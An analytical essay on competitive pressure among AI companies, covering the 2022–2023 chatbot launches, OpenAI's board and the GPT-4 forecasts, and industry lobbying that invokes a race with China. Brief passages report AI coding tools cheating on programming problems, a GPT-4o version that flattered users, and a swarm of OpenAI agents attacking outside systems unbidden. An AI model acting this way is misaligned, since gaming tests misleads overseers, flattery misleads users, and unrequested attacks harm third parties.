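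Part of this is already happening. In June 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its model Claude was writing more than 80 percent of the company's internal code, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). OpenAI said in September that it had built an "automated research intern". Amodei writes that AI progress has sped up drastically since about summer 2026, mainly because AI is helping to build its successors.

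How far this will go is uncertain. Arbel and Tokson point out that AI systems have so far improved by roughly equal steps each time developers multiplied the resources behind them, so each step has required more resources than the last. They expect chips, factories and electricity to become the bottleneck. The Gulf War example has a related weakness. The coalition already had its superior tanks and aircraft in the desert, whereas a laboratory that is three months ahead has better designs that somebody still has to build. Aschenbrenner answers that robots will do the building, and that hacking might disable an enemy's forces before anyone needs new weapons.

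Of the four pressures, only this one could make a short delay catastrophic and not just expensive. Without it, a country that falls behind in AI can catch up, as countries have done with most technologies.

### Evidence from inside the firms

In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, a paper by Miles Brundage, who used to work on policy at OpenAI, contains some of the best evidence of competitive pressure. As of 2025, the safety policies of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each allowed the company to relax its safeguards if other companies relaxed theirs. Firms don't usually write such a clause unless they think they might need it.

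Brundage also looked at how long companies test their models before release. In 2025, outside testers had days or a few weeks with a new model, whereas two years earlier companies sometimes held models back for many months. Companies might have become better at testing, but Brundage suggests that if this explained all of the change, they would be fixing more of the known or easily discovered faults before release. Instead, OpenAI had to withdraw a version of GPT-4o that flattered its users, and people reported that Anthropic's Claude Code and other coding tools cheated on programming problems. This evidence is more suggestive than conclusive, because newer models can do more and so can go wrong in more ways.

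In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a letter asking the US government to help make a slowdown possible. Its key claim is that every company and country is "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow that acceleration" (Communicate Online, *AI leaders urge US government to prepare safeguards as automation accelerates*). According to Fortune (2026), the signers included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao.

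These people know the pressure firsthand, but they also have more say than almost anyone else over how fast their companies go, so it suits them to say that they can't control the pace. In September Pachocki wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep "scaling at maximum speed for much longer". Only days earlier, OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra, which it called a "generational leap".

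Someone who was frightened of the pace and unable to change it would behave that way, but so would a company that liked going fast and employed some frightened people. What employees say fits both explanations, so to tell them apart one has to look at what happened when companies did slow down.

### Two conclusions from the same pressure

People who agree that the pressure is real draw opposite conclusions from it. Some conclude that the race must be won. Aschenbrenner calls the hope for an early safety treaty "fanciful", because any government that took the risks seriously enough to sign would also see how much it could gain by cheating. Cheating on an AI treaty might give a country a decisive advantage. In the 1980s, by contrast, America and the Soviet Union could safely reduce their arsenals because each kept thousands of warheads, so a cheat who built a few more would have gained little.

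Aschenbrenner therefore proposes that democracies build a lead of about two years and use part of it for safety, for example by delaying six months at a critical moment. Once its victory was clear, America would offer China a share of the benefits and promise not to interfere in China's affairs.

Amodei set out a similar plan, the "entente strategy", in *Machines of Loving Grace* in 2024. A coalition of democracies would secure its supply of chips, build quickly and keep chips and chipmaking equipment from its adversaries. It would use AI to gain military superiority and would offer to share AI's benefits with countries that supported it. More and more countries would join, until even the coalition's worst enemies were better off giving up the contest. In *The AGI Entente Delusion*, the physicist Max Tegmark calls the strategy fundamentally flawed and contrary to America's own security interests.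 Anthropic has kept to the part of the strategy about staying ahead. Ferguson quotes a May 2026 company statement urging American policymakers "to lock in a 12-24 month lead".

The Trump administration also wants to win, but it sees a different purpose in having a lead. Aschenbrenner wants one so that America has time to be careful. Hegseth has told the armed forces to accept imperfect alignment for the sake of speed, which uses up that time. The AI Action Plan also calls for the government to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its framework for managing AI risks. Those deletions seem unlikely to speed up AI development. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress not to create any new body to regulate AI, and said that states should not be allowed to regulate its development.

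Others conclude that the race itself is the danger. Hendrycks and his co-authors imagine generals who believe that automating their weapons carries a 10 percent chance of human extinction, and that not automating them carries a 99 percent chance of losing a war. Generals on both sides might automate, though both sides would prefer that neither did.

They compare competition among AI developers to natural selection, which requires only that things differ, pass on their characteristics and spread at different rates. AI systems and the companies that make them meet these conditions, so the cautious ones may die out even if most people in the industry are cautious. Their proposed remedies include safety rules that bind every company equally and cooperation between states.

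Ferguson describes "two barely controlled AI races", one among a handful of companies and one between the superpowers. He compares the companies to the five Mafia families in *The Godfather*, who fight over a huge new market while the authorities look on. He wants all the companies to sign a binding agreement to stop releasing ever more advanced models to the public, and he wants America and China to negotiate arms control for AI.

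His greatest fear is about Taiwan, which makes nearly all of the most advanced chips. China's leaders can see that America is ahead and may soon be further ahead, so they might decide to take control of the island's chip industry while they still can.

Aschenbrenner says that treaties are unstable because a lead of a few months could be decisive. That would make racing dangerous too, because a country that is falling behind would have a strong reason to attack before the leader gets too far ahead. Aschenbrenner himself writes that the incentives to strike first "will be tremendous". His argument against treaties therefore doesn't show that racing is safer.

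Ferguson's plan has its own difficulty. As he says, the Soviet Union was not ready to discuss limits on its weapons until it had caught up. He thinks China should be readier because being behind makes it vulnerable. Aschenbrenner also expects China to make a deal if it is behind, but only once it knows it has lost.

Sarah Kreps, who contributed to the same collection as Brundage, fits neither group. She thinks rivals are most likely to miscalculate while nobody knows how close anyone is to AGI, so getting through this period quickly and openly might be safer than drawing it out. Brundage would disagree, because he sees the speed as the danger. It's also not obvious why countries in a hurry would be open with each other.

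### What defenders say to the critics

Defenders have three answers to the critics. The first is that the rivalry came before the rhetoric. OpenAI was already changing its structure to keep up with better-funded rivals in 2019, more than three years before Nadella announced that a race had started. America and China were also competing in many areas before either had a valuable language model. This is a good answer to anyone who says that talk created the competition. It is a weaker answer to the claim that talk made the competition worse, because rhetoric can intensify a rivalry that already exists.

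Another reply is that changing the rhetoric would leave the incentives in place. Arbel and Tokson largely accept this for competition among companies. A fund manager can choose between OpenAI and Google without thinking of them as racing. The reply is less clearly right for governments, which have to guess what their rivals intend, partly from what those rivals say.

Defenders also say that explaining behaviour by incentives is not the same as praising it. Hendrycks and his co-authors, for example, describe the pressure on companies as almost irresistible but want governments to resist it. They cite the Ford Pinto, a 1970s car whose fuel tank tended to explode in crashes. By their account, Ford knew about the fault and calculated that fixing it would cost $11 a car, but sold the car anyway. Its president said that "safety doesn't sell." That incentive explains what Ford did, but a jury still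 found the company liable.

### How much room is left

Amodei's September essay sorts the possible steps by who can take them. One company can let in outside evaluators by itself. To limit the speed of progress, companies in democratic countries would have to act together, and they would need the government's help because the law makes some forms of coordination difficult. Slowing down the whole world would take an understanding with China. Whether a company can slow down therefore depends on which step is meant, and showing that it can't bring about a global slowdown doesn't show that it can't act alone.

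Strong incentives can also leave more than one option open. Amodei says that Anthropic has often given up revenue, or a large part of its commercial lead, for its mission. If so, it still stayed competitive, since Karpf found it ahead of OpenAI in 2026. Perhaps it was lucky, or its reputation for caution helped it attract staff and customers. Either way, competition didn't always force it to move as fast as possible.

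Amodei's own judgement of what is possible has changed too. In January 2026 Amodei called the idea of stopping or even substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable", but in September wrote that "we must slow the pace". Competition had not eased in the meantime. Amodei attributed the change to the speed of progress and to an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked outside computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. Amodei still thinks that a full pause is neither feasible nor desirable. But since Amodei came to support slowing down while competition continued, the January view was probably a judgement about the drawbacks of slowing down rather than a description of a fixed limit.

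Firms under competitive pressure also help create it. Karpf accepts that firms are racing for market share and investors' cash, but argues that nothing about AI's future is inevitable, because regulation changes what the market rewards. The American nuclear industry accepted such a change after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island plant. Every nuclear utility in the country joined a common safety institute, so none lost ground to a less careful rival by doing so.

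Ferguson writes that the US government has taken "a conscious decision not to regulate AI", and some of the companies have worked to keep it that way. Leading the Future, a political action committee backed by OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, has raised more than $125 million. It argues that rules would help China gain "global AI superiority". The New York legislator Alex Bores has accused OpenAI of trying to weaken or defeat state proposals for mandatory outside audits. If a company avoids audits only because its rivals do, it would be better off under a law that required them of everyone. When a company lobbies against such a law, pressure from rivals can't be its only reason for avoiding audits.

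Governments don't always behave as though every month counted either. In May 2026 President Trump postponed an order that would have set up a voluntary review of new models, saying he didn't want to get in the way of America's lead over China. He signed a weaker version twelve days later. Yet *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, Dubach's review of how the 2024 forecasts have turned out, finds that Washington has loosened its export controls, when Aschenbrenner had expected it to tighten security. A government that thought a few months' lead would decide the future of the free world would be unlikely to postpone a safety review to protect that lead while also letting its rival buy better chips.

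## Did the firms' own release decisions start the competition of 2022–2023?

In early November 2022, Google, Anthropic and OpenAI each had a chatbot that the public couldn't use. By the end of March 2023, all three had released one, and so had Microsoft. If competition leaves AI companies no choice about their pace, that constraint should be visible in these five months. The period is also easier to study than most, because people inside the companies described to journalists, and later to a court, who decided what.

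### A rivalry older than the chatbots

The companies were rivals long before 2022. *Musk v. Altman live updates* (Wang, 2026) reports that OpenAI's Sam Altman told a court in May 2026 that he almost didn't start the company because Google seemed so far ahead. He was testifying in a lawsuit brought by Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI, paid for much of its early work, and accuses its leaders of betraying its charitable mission.

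Joshua Achiam, now OpenAI's "chief futurist", told the same court about a 2018 staff meeting at which Musk explained why he was leaving the board. Musk said Tesla would speed up its own AI work. He was also unhappy with OpenAI's progress in overtaking Google's DeepMind, and wanted to move faster on his own. Several of the safety staff asked what would happen if he set off a race to build AGI. Achiam told him that such a race was an "unsafe proposition". Musk called him a jackass, and Achiam's colleagues later gave him a trophy inscribed "Never stop being a jackass for safety".

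Achiam testified on OpenAI's side and has held more than $10 million of its equity, and his story favors the company because it presents Musk as the one in a hurry. But it suggests that people at OpenAI understood, four years before ChatGPT, how one laboratory's haste could spread to the others. It also counts against any claim that the releases of 2022 and 2023 created the competition from nothing. The new competition in those months was over how quickly the laboratories could get products to the public.

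### Google and Anthropic wait

In 2020 Google used the transformer, its own invention, to build a chatbot called Meena. The Meena team wanted to put it into Google Assistant. Executives refused, saying it didn't meet Google's standards for safety and fairness. According to *How AI Kingpins Lost the Chatbot War*, they were also sensitive to criticism after firing two prominent AI ethics researchers.

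According to Fox Business' *How Google became cautious of AI and gave Microsoft an opening*, two Google researchers, Daniel De Freitas and Noam Shazeer, kept pushing for a release and quit when management stalled. They founded Character.AI, which opened its own chatbots to the public in September 2022. Google clearly lost valuable researchers because it was cautious, which supports the fear of losing staff that defenders of race talk often cite. But losing them didn't change Google's mind. Its executives waited for about two years, even though they had a working chatbot and employees who wanted to launch it.

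Google seems to have held back because it feared the consequences of a mistake, rather than to prevent a race. At a staff meeting in December 2022, employees asked whether the company had missed an opportunity, since it had had LaMDA, Meena's successor, "for a while". Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, and its head of AI, Jeff Dean, replied that the company had similar capabilities but that a mistake would do it more harm, because people have to trust the answers they get from Google (Newsio, 2022). That is a sensible reason for a company with billions of users to hold back, but it can disappear once customers start to admire a competitor's chatbot.

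Anthropic's reason was closer to what critics of racing would like to hear. It trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. Anthropic wrote in *Core views on AI safety* (2023) that it didn't want to speed up AI progress and tried to be careful about demonstrating what the newest models could do. Dario Amodei was blunter in February 2026, saying that the company had worried a release would "kick off an arms race" and that waiting had been "very commercially expensive" (Tech Newsday's *Amodei says Anthropic had Claude before ChatGPT* (2026)). He said this almost four years after the decision, and his company benefits from a reputation for restraint, but his account fits what Anthropic wrote in March 2023.

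Anthropic hadn't promised to withhold Claude permanently, and it began to deploy the model once "the gap between it and the public state of the art" had shrunk. In effect, its policy was not to release first, which delays a race only until another developer does.

Meta released its chatbot, BlenderBot, months before ChatGPT came out, but it attracted little attention and flopped. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, said that it was boring "because it was made safe". For example, it would change the subject if a user asked about religion (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2023). Meta released another model, Galactica, but withdrew it after three days. So a public chatbot could start a race only if people liked it.

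### Thirteen days in November

OpenAI's staff had spent 2022 preparing GPT-4, a much stronger model than anything the company had on sale. It was nearly ready, and the company planned to release it in early 2023 with a few chatbots that would let people try it. In mid-November, an executive told staff to release a chatbot in two weeks, using an older model, GPT-3.5.

In a column that Picciano (2023) reprinted under the title *ChatGPT Is Kicking Off an A.I. Arms Race!*, Kevin Roose of the New York Times gives two reasons for the change. Some executives worried rivals might upstage OpenAI by releasing their own chatbots before GPT-4. They also thought feedback on the old model would help them improve the new one. Roose's sources were unnamed people with inside knowledge of OpenAI, which declined to comment. ChatGPT came out on 30 November, thirteen days after the order.

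So OpenAI could have kept to its own plan and waited a few months. Roose reports no demand from customers, investors or the government that it release sooner.

The executives had some reason to think little was at stake. Other companies were already paying to use GPT-3.5, so ChatGPT was mostly a free and convenient way to talk to it. OpenAI called the release a "low key research preview". Many employees, including some who worked on safety, didn't realize ChatGPT had launched, according to an account that Willison (2023) quotes. Some who did know bet on how many people would use it in the first week. The highest guess was 100,000, but it had a million users within five days.

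The launch therefore seems unlikely to have been a deliberate attempt to start a race. But OpenAI did hurry because of its competitors, and its executives may have been wrong about how soon those competitors would launch. Google and Anthropic, the rivals with the best comparable systems, were both holding back, and no evidence has emerged that either was about to launch. Some people in the field suspect that OpenAI had heard how good Claude was, but nobody has confirmed this. If they are right, Anthropic's caution backfired, because a competitor that knew about the model but not why Anthropic was holding it back would expect a launch.

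OpenAI couldn't see its rivals' plans, just as governments can't see each other's. This uncertainty is a real constraint, though a weaker one than a rival's actual product. OpenAI released its chatbot because it thought another company might release one, and that release gave its rivals an actual product to respond to.

### What the board knew

OpenAI's nonprofit board was responsible for keeping the company to its mission, which gave its members more power than most directors have to put safety ahead of being first. They didn't get the chance to use that power before ChatGPT was released. Helen Toner, who joined the board in 2021, testified that she learned of ChatGPT from screenshots on Twitter, according to Robertson, Lopatto and Field (2026). She wasn't surprised, because she was used to the board not knowing much about what the company did.

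Shivon Zilis, another member at the time, said the whole board had "voiced extreme concern" about such a big event happening "without any semblance of board communication". *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* describes similar testimony from a third member, Tasha McCauley.

The press reports of this testimony don't quite agree. Daily Journal's *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies* (2026) says Toner was describing the launch of ChatGPT, whereas Local News Matters (2026) connects her complaint that the board "did not know about it beforehand" with "ChatGPT-4". Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026) could suggest that the board objected while the company was still preparing the release, which is impossible if its members learned of it afterwards.

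None of the three witnesses is neutral. Zilis works for Musk's company Neuralink and has four children with him. Toner and McCauley lost their seats after the board's failed attempt to remove Altman in 2023. Still, their accounts agree on the main point. Altman rejected the wider charge of dishonesty and said, "I was not trying to deceive the board," which could be true even if he hadn't told them.

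OpenAI never asked the directors who could have refused the launch, which weakens any claim that competition forced it. This is much weaker evidence that they would have refused. They might well have approved the launch if Altman had told them in mid-November that the company was going to put a free chat window on a model it already sold, and that perhaps 100,000 people would use it. In 2023 Zilis voted for the Microsoft deal that brought in $10 billion, so at least one of the concerned directors was willing to approve commercial expansion.

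### Code red, Bing and Bard

In December 2022 Pichai declared a "code red" at Google. By the end of January the company had told one of its AI teams in an internal memo to "prioritize working on a response to ChatGPT", Fortune (2023) reported. Google also set up a "green lane" to speed up safety and ethics reviews of its products.

After waiting for years, Google reversed its policy within weeks, under the same chief executive. Chatbots hadn't become much safer since the autumn. They still made things up, and Google still had billions of users who trusted it. But another company's chatbot had suddenly become famous and might draw people away from Google's search engine, which earned most of its money. The reversal is the best evidence from the period that competition can limit what a company feels able to do.

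Microsoft was in a different position. As OpenAI's biggest backer, it benefited from ChatGPT's success, and its search engine, Bing, had few users to lose. It chose to challenge Google. On 7 February 2023, Satya Nadella presented a version of Bing with AI chat and announced that a race was starting. "We're going to move fast," he said, in the account that Pollack Media carries, and he promised new things every day. He also said in an interview that he wanted people to know that Microsoft had made Google dance. His boast about starting the race suggests that he didn't feel forced into it.

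The new Bing was running GPT-4, though Microsoft wouldn't name the model at the launch and only admitted it in March, according to Neuron Makers. Members of the public were therefore using GPT-4 about five weeks before OpenAI announced it. Toner testified that Microsoft had released a version without approval from the Deployment Safety Board, which the two companies had created to review risky models before release (Local News Matters). The Bing chatbot then behaved so oddly in long conversations that Microsoft had to limit their length.

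A New York Times investigation, partly reprinted in the Barrington Hills Observer (2023), found that the big companies worried about inaccurate or biased chatbots but put those worries aside, at least for a while. The reporters quoted an internal email in which a Microsoft executive stressed how important speed had become.

Google had announced its own chatbot, Bard, the day before the Bing event. A promotional clip showed Bard getting a fact wrong, and on 2 March Google's employees questioned Pichai about the company's plans after what Mollman (2023) calls a "demoralizing" demonstration. Google didn't open Bard to the public until 21 March, almost four months after ChatGPT appeared, and then only to a limited number of people and with a smaller version of LaMDA. Google had the most to lose and had declared a code red, but it could still take that long over a cautious release. It suffered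 some embarrassment for being late, but it remained one of the leading AI companies.

Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute called the result "toxic competition" and blamed the push to retain dominance. That explanation fits Google fairly well, but Microsoft did not dominate search and was hoping to take some of Google's share.

### The forecasts that OpenAI commissioned

OpenAI released GPT-4 under that name on 14 March 2023, the same day that Anthropic made Claude available to customers. The *GPT-4 System Card*, a long document about the model's dangers that OpenAI published with the release, includes a short section on "acceleration risk". OpenAI used this term for the risk that racing would lower safety standards, spread bad norms and bring powerful AI sooner, each of which would make AI more dangerous for society.

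OpenAI had recruited forecasters, chosen for their track records in forecasting competitions, to study this risk. It asked them how changing the timing of GPT-4's release, its publicity and how it was sold would affect concrete signs of acceleration. They predicted that waiting another six months would reduce acceleration, as would a quieter launch than GPT-3's in 2020.

OpenAI released GPT-4 without waiting the six months, and it publicized the launch. It streamed a live demonstration, had partner companies ready with products built on the model, and gave access to everyone who paid for ChatGPT.

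OpenAI wrote that it had already spent six months on safety research, risk assessment and improvements before the launch, partly because of acceleration risk. It also said it had learned from "recent deployments" that keeping quiet may not help much when a new capability is easy for anyone to use. It presumably meant ChatGPT, and the point is a good one, since OpenAI had barely announced ChatGPT and it still found a huge audience. But this argument only addresses publicity, and OpenAI gave no reason in the card for rejecting the longer wait.

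OpenAI didn't publish the size of the predicted effects, so outsiders can't tell whether delaying GPT-4 by six months would have slowed its rivals by five months or by a week. It also called its forecasting methods experimental and didn't say when it made the forecasts. The date matters because by March Google was already rushing and GPT-4 was already in Bing. At that point, a delay by OpenAI alone would have kept GPT-4 from ChatGPT's users but not from Bing's.

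In its analysis, OpenAI also named causes of acceleration that it didn't control, such as government innovation policies and the know-how that scientists pass to one another. It expected that GPT-4's main international effect would be to increase demand for competing products in other countries. Baidu, the Chinese search company, was already planning a chatbot for March.

The forecasts are therefore poor evidence about how much a slower launch would have changed, but much better evidence about what OpenAI knew. The company had identified racing as a danger, paid for expert advice on how to reduce it and published that advice, but then didn't follow it. Other constraints may have affected its decision, but it knew that a slower launch was an option.

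In a footnote to the same section, OpenAI quoted its Charter, which promises that if a careful project with good values comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does, OpenAI will stop competing with it and start helping it. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. Because the promise applies only when AGI is close, it did not limit what OpenAI did in the spring of 2023, although a race that starts over chatbots could still be going on by then.

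### Claude's delay as a signal

Seven months after GPT-4's release, Toner, Andrew Imbrie and Owen Daniels praised a competitor of OpenAI in *Decoding Intentions* (2023) for doing what OpenAI hadn't done. They wrote the paper for CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University where Toner is director of strategy. It is about how governments and companies can make their stated intentions in AI credible.

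Its central idea is the costly signal, a statement or action for which the sender will pay a price if they don't keep their word. Any company can announce that it cares about safety, so the announcement tells listeners very little. If the company stands to lose money or reputation by breaking its word, they have more reason to believe it. Imbrie, Daniels and Toner describe four kinds:

- *Tying hands:* making a public commitment that would be embarrassing to break, such as a promise to test models.
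- *Sunk costs:* paying at the start, for example by building a large testing facility.
- *Installment costs:* committing to keep paying in the future, for example by submitting to regular verification.
- *Reducible costs:* paying at the start but possibly earning the money back later, as with investment in models that are easier to interpret.

They treated Claude's delay as an installment cost, because Anthropic gave up possible revenue for as long as it waited. In their view, the delay showed that Anthropic was willing to avoid the "frantic corner-cutting" that ChatGPT's release seemed to have spurred. They thought OpenAI had also tried to send a signal with the GPT-4 system card, but that ChatGPT's launch had overshadowed it.

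Anthropic gave something up by delaying Claude's release, and it is reasonable to think better of the company for it. But the delay could work as a signal to rivals only if they knew about it, and Anthropic did not publicly explain why it had held Claude back until March 2023, when the rush was well under way. In November 2022, when OpenAI's executives were worrying about being upstaged, an announcement that Anthropic would not be the first to release a powerful chatbot might have calmed them a little. But it would also have revealed that Anthropic had a powerful chatbot, which might have alarmed them more.

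Altman asked to speak to Toner and told her he was concerned about the paper's content at a time when the US Federal Trade Commission was investigating OpenAI. According to Futurism, he reprimanded her in an email that the New York Times saw, saying that the paper put the company at risk. The Decoder's *Sam Altman's short-lived ouster from OpenAI was boardroom power struggle* cites a New Yorker report that he then played board members off against one another to get her removed. According to McCauley's testimony, Altman falsely told another board member that McCauley wanted Toner to go.

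The board fired Altman on 17 November 2023. He returned within days, after employees threatened to resign and Microsoft offered to hire them, and Toner and two other board members left. Toner denies that the firing had a single cause, whether the paragraphs about Claude or anything else. She testified that the board acted on "a pattern of behavior" involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*).

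Altman's reported objection, that the paper could hurt OpenAI, matters more to the question of who started the race than the quarrel itself. He may also have thought the paper was wrong about ChatGPT, but he isn't reported to have told Toner that.

### Would the race have come anyway?

If OpenAI's executives had stuck to their plan in November 2022, the company would have released GPT-4 and its chatbots in early 2023. GPT-4 was much better than the model behind ChatGPT, so Google might have been even more alarmed. If so, the decision to release ChatGPT early brought the race forward by perhaps three or four months.

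A longer delay would have required more companies to hold back. If OpenAI had skipped the November launch and then given GPT-4 the extra six months, its first popular chatbot would have appeared in September 2023, more than nine months after ChatGPT did. Microsoft would have had to keep GPT-4 out of Bing until then. Google and Anthropic would have had to go on waiting, and they might have, since nothing had yet happened to change their minds. Character.AI's chatbots were already public, and nobody knows what Meta would have done. LeCun thought BlenderBot had failed because it was too careful, so Meta's next attempt might well have been livelier.

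That makes it likely that somebody would have released a hit before very long. The ingredients were widely available, and several companies were trying.

But the years before ChatGPT give reason to doubt that the race was inevitable. When GPT-3 appeared in 2020, anyone in the industry could see what large language models were starting to do. At Google, Dean urged colleagues to pool their computing power and train one giant model, but the company's leaders didn't take up the idea until ChatGPT frightened them. Researchers at Meta asked for more resources for language models, but their bosses weren't interested. Chinese companies treated large models as one project among many. For more than two years, well-funded competitors knew about the technology but mostly didn't rush to develop it until ChatGPT proved that the public wanted it. Nobody knows how long that proof would have taken to come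 from elsewhere. It might have been six months or several years.

Even a few months' delay could have been useful, depending on how companies used it. They might have tested their chatbots for longer, or agreed on common standards before they were competing for customers. But they might also have trained bigger models in private, which would have made the first public release more powerful and the competition after it worse.

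The timing also affects which firms can credibly claim they had no choice. Google has the best claim, from December 2022 onwards, because a rival's product threatened its main business, though even Google could wait almost four months before releasing Bard. Microsoft's claim is the weakest. OpenAI's depends on the date. In November 2022 it acted on a fear about what others might do. By March 2023 it could point to Google's code red, Bard and the many investors looking for the next ChatGPT. That pressure was real, but most of it resulted from OpenAI's own decision to release ChatGPT four months earlier.

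## Who argues from a race with China, and what they ask for

In the winter of 2022–2023, the rivals that worried AI companies were mostly American, but in Washington these companies usually talk about China. The day after Donald Trump's inauguration in January 2025, Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of the data company Scale AI, ran a full-page advertisement in the Washington Post. It read "Dear President Trump, America Must Win the AI War", and a code underneath led to a letter with a five-point plan for winning. Scale AI had won a $249 million Pentagon deal in 2022.

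"When the Chips Are Down", a 2026 paper by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Liu, Coleman Snell and Shakeel Hashim, traces how the tech industry has used a supposed race with China to get the policies it wants. Liu based much of the Transformer article about Silicon Valley and Washington on that research. The article draws on advertisements, testimony to Congress, companies' submissions to the government, campaign websites, earlier journalism and interviews with China specialists.

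Such material is good evidence of who asked for what, but weaker evidence of how effective the argument is, because Liu selects occasions when somebody invoked China and doesn't count those when lobbyists made other arguments. There must have been many of those. Public Citizen's *Generative Influence* found that 3,570 federal lobbyists worked on AI in 2025, more than a quarter of all federal lobbyists, up from 11 percent in 2020.

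### From 2017 to 2025

Liu's history begins with China's 2017 plan for AI. The consultancy Booz Allen and the think tank CSIS responded with a sponsored article in The Atlantic that compared the coming contest to the space race. Consumer technology companies soon argued that the contest was a reason not to regulate them, and defence companies argued that it was a reason to buy their products. Wang told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as America. Alex Karp, who runs the defence software company Palantir, said that either "we own AI" or China and Russia will.

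The Pentagon's budget request for AI rose from roughly $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, and Palantir won contracts worth up to $10 billion. Liu doesn't show that the warnings caused the spending. Generals may have wanted it anyway after seeing drones used in Ukraine.

Under President Biden, the US began trying to keep China from reaching AGI first, mainly by denying it advanced chips. Several officials behind this policy had worked at CSET, the Georgetown research centre. CSET and RAND, another research organization that influenced the administration, both received money from Open Philanthropy, a foundation concerned with global catastrophes. The foundation had also given $30 million to OpenAI and has close links with Anthropic.

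Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, is also the main funder of Transformer, which Hashim edits, and it funds the Tarbell Center, where Liu is a resident journalist. Liu discloses the funding in the article. Some of the people who wrote this history therefore get money from an institution that appears in it. They don't seem to have treated it leniently, since Liu names it among the groups that shaped Biden's policy and calls Anthropic's Dario Amodei a key player in spreading the ideas behind that policy.

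A more serious worry is that the authors had made up their minds. Ó hÉigeartaigh had been criticizing race talk since 2018, and in The Wire China he and others had already accused American companies of using fear of Chinese AGI to lobby against oversight. But *Analysing the US-China “AI Cold War” Narrative* (He and Heeks), a review of the academic and policy literature, cites other critics who thought that the cold war story served technology firms and defence contractors.

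Trump's officials kept the race framing but changed the policy. Several of them doubt that AGI is close, and for them winning means getting the world to use American technology. One White House adviser, Sriram Krishnan, called the idea of AGI's imminent arrival "a distraction". Many of these officials came from the industry. Krishnan had been a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, Michael Kratsios had been a managing director at Scale AI, and David Sacks had invested in Palantir, Meta, Amazon and xAI.

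### Four requests

**Zuckerberg in the Senate, 2018.** Mark Zuckerberg testified after the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained the data of millions of Facebook users. Two years earlier he had gone jogging around Tiananmen Square to try to charm the Chinese government, but he now warned senators of "a real strategic and competitive threat" from Chinese technology companies. If America restricted innovation in areas such as facial recognition, he said, "we're going to fall behind Chinese competitors" with different rules. His notes for the hearing warned against breaking up Facebook and described American technology companies as a "key asset for America", according to *Mutually Assured Deregulation*.

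Zuckerberg's claim about facial recognition may well have been right, and it was a reason for caution about rules that might slow that research. But the hearing was mostly about a different kind of rule. The scandal was about a consultancy getting hold of people's personal data, and a rule against that needn't have slowed anybody's research on recognizing faces.

California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill, would have made companies test their most powerful models for safety before releasing them. Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website, stopsb1047.com, to get Californians to contact their assembly members about the bill. The site included a warning that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". The firm's co-founder Marc Andreessen had made the same case in an essay against safety regulation, calling Chinese dominance "the single greatest risk of AI".

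The warning could be true only if the tests would have delayed American companies long enough for China to overtake them. The leading companies already tested their models, so the relevant delay was whatever the bill would have added. A few extra weeks seem unlikely to decide which country leads, but years of lawsuits over what counted as adequate testing might have mattered more. Voters could not tell from the slogan which to expect. The governor vetoed the bill that September.

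**OpenAI and the Action Plan, 2025.** The third case is the most detailed, because OpenAI wrote its argument down. In March 2025 the White House was collecting suggestions for its AI Action Plan, and OpenAI (2025) sent fifteen pages signed by Chris Lehane, its head of global affairs. They describe a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030" and an American lead that "is not wide and is narrowing". The evidence for the narrowing is DeepSeek's R1, which OpenAI nonetheless rated as at best level with several American models. Liu counts more than 30 mentions of China and finds it invoked in every one of the proposals, which include:

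- relief from the 781 AI bills then before state legislatures, in return for a "purely voluntary" partnership with the federal government
- protection for training AI on copyrighted works
- tax credits, loans and government guarantees for data centres, and exemptions from environmental review
- faster approval for government agencies to buy AI tools
- continued strict controls on exporting advanced chips to China, and perhaps wider ones

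China matters a good deal to some of these requests and hardly at all to others. OpenAI complained that approving a cloud product for federal use took 12 to 18 months, compared with one to three months in the private sector, with no clear evidence of better protection. If that is true, the government should fix it whether or not China is competing in AI.

OpenAI did have an argument about China on state laws. It argued that states can enforce their rules more easily on American companies than on Chinese ones, so the rules might burden only the American companies. How much this matters depends on the rule, and OpenAI's example of a bill it wanted protection from was SB 1047, which had failed six months earlier.

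OpenAI made the boldest of these arguments, which concerns copyright. It reasoned that Chinese developers will train on everything whatever the law says, so if American developers can't, "the race for AI is effectively over" and authors get little protection in exchange. Even if this is right, it shows that American companies need access to the books, not that they need it free of charge. Congress could let them use any book and require them to pay a set fee. OpenAI could answer that the fees would slow it down, but that is an argument about money, and OpenAI would need to say how much slower it would be.

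Other companies sent the White House similar letters. Google wrote of a "global AI competition" and also wanted federal law to override state laws on frontier models. Anthropic welcomed the effort to strengthen American dominance and asked the government to remove barriers to rapid deployment. It also wanted federal agencies to be able to "rapidly assess any powerful AI system".

**The ten-year moratorium, 2025.** Two months later the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have stopped states from regulating AI for a decade. Arbel and Tokson collected some of the arguments for it. The leader of a technology trade group called the moratorium "important in the race against China". A lobbyist said that a "fractured, state-by-state system will only slow us down", and advertisements warned against letting China "get the upper hand". The American Edge Project, which Meta funds, ran Facebook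 and television advertisements about protecting America's competitive edge. Its chief executive said a patchwork of state laws would let China surge ahead.

Fifty sets of rules are harder to follow than one, which is a good argument for a single federal law. But the moratorium would have removed the state rules without replacing them with a federal one. A company worried only about having to follow different rules in each state could have asked for the moratorium and a federal law together.

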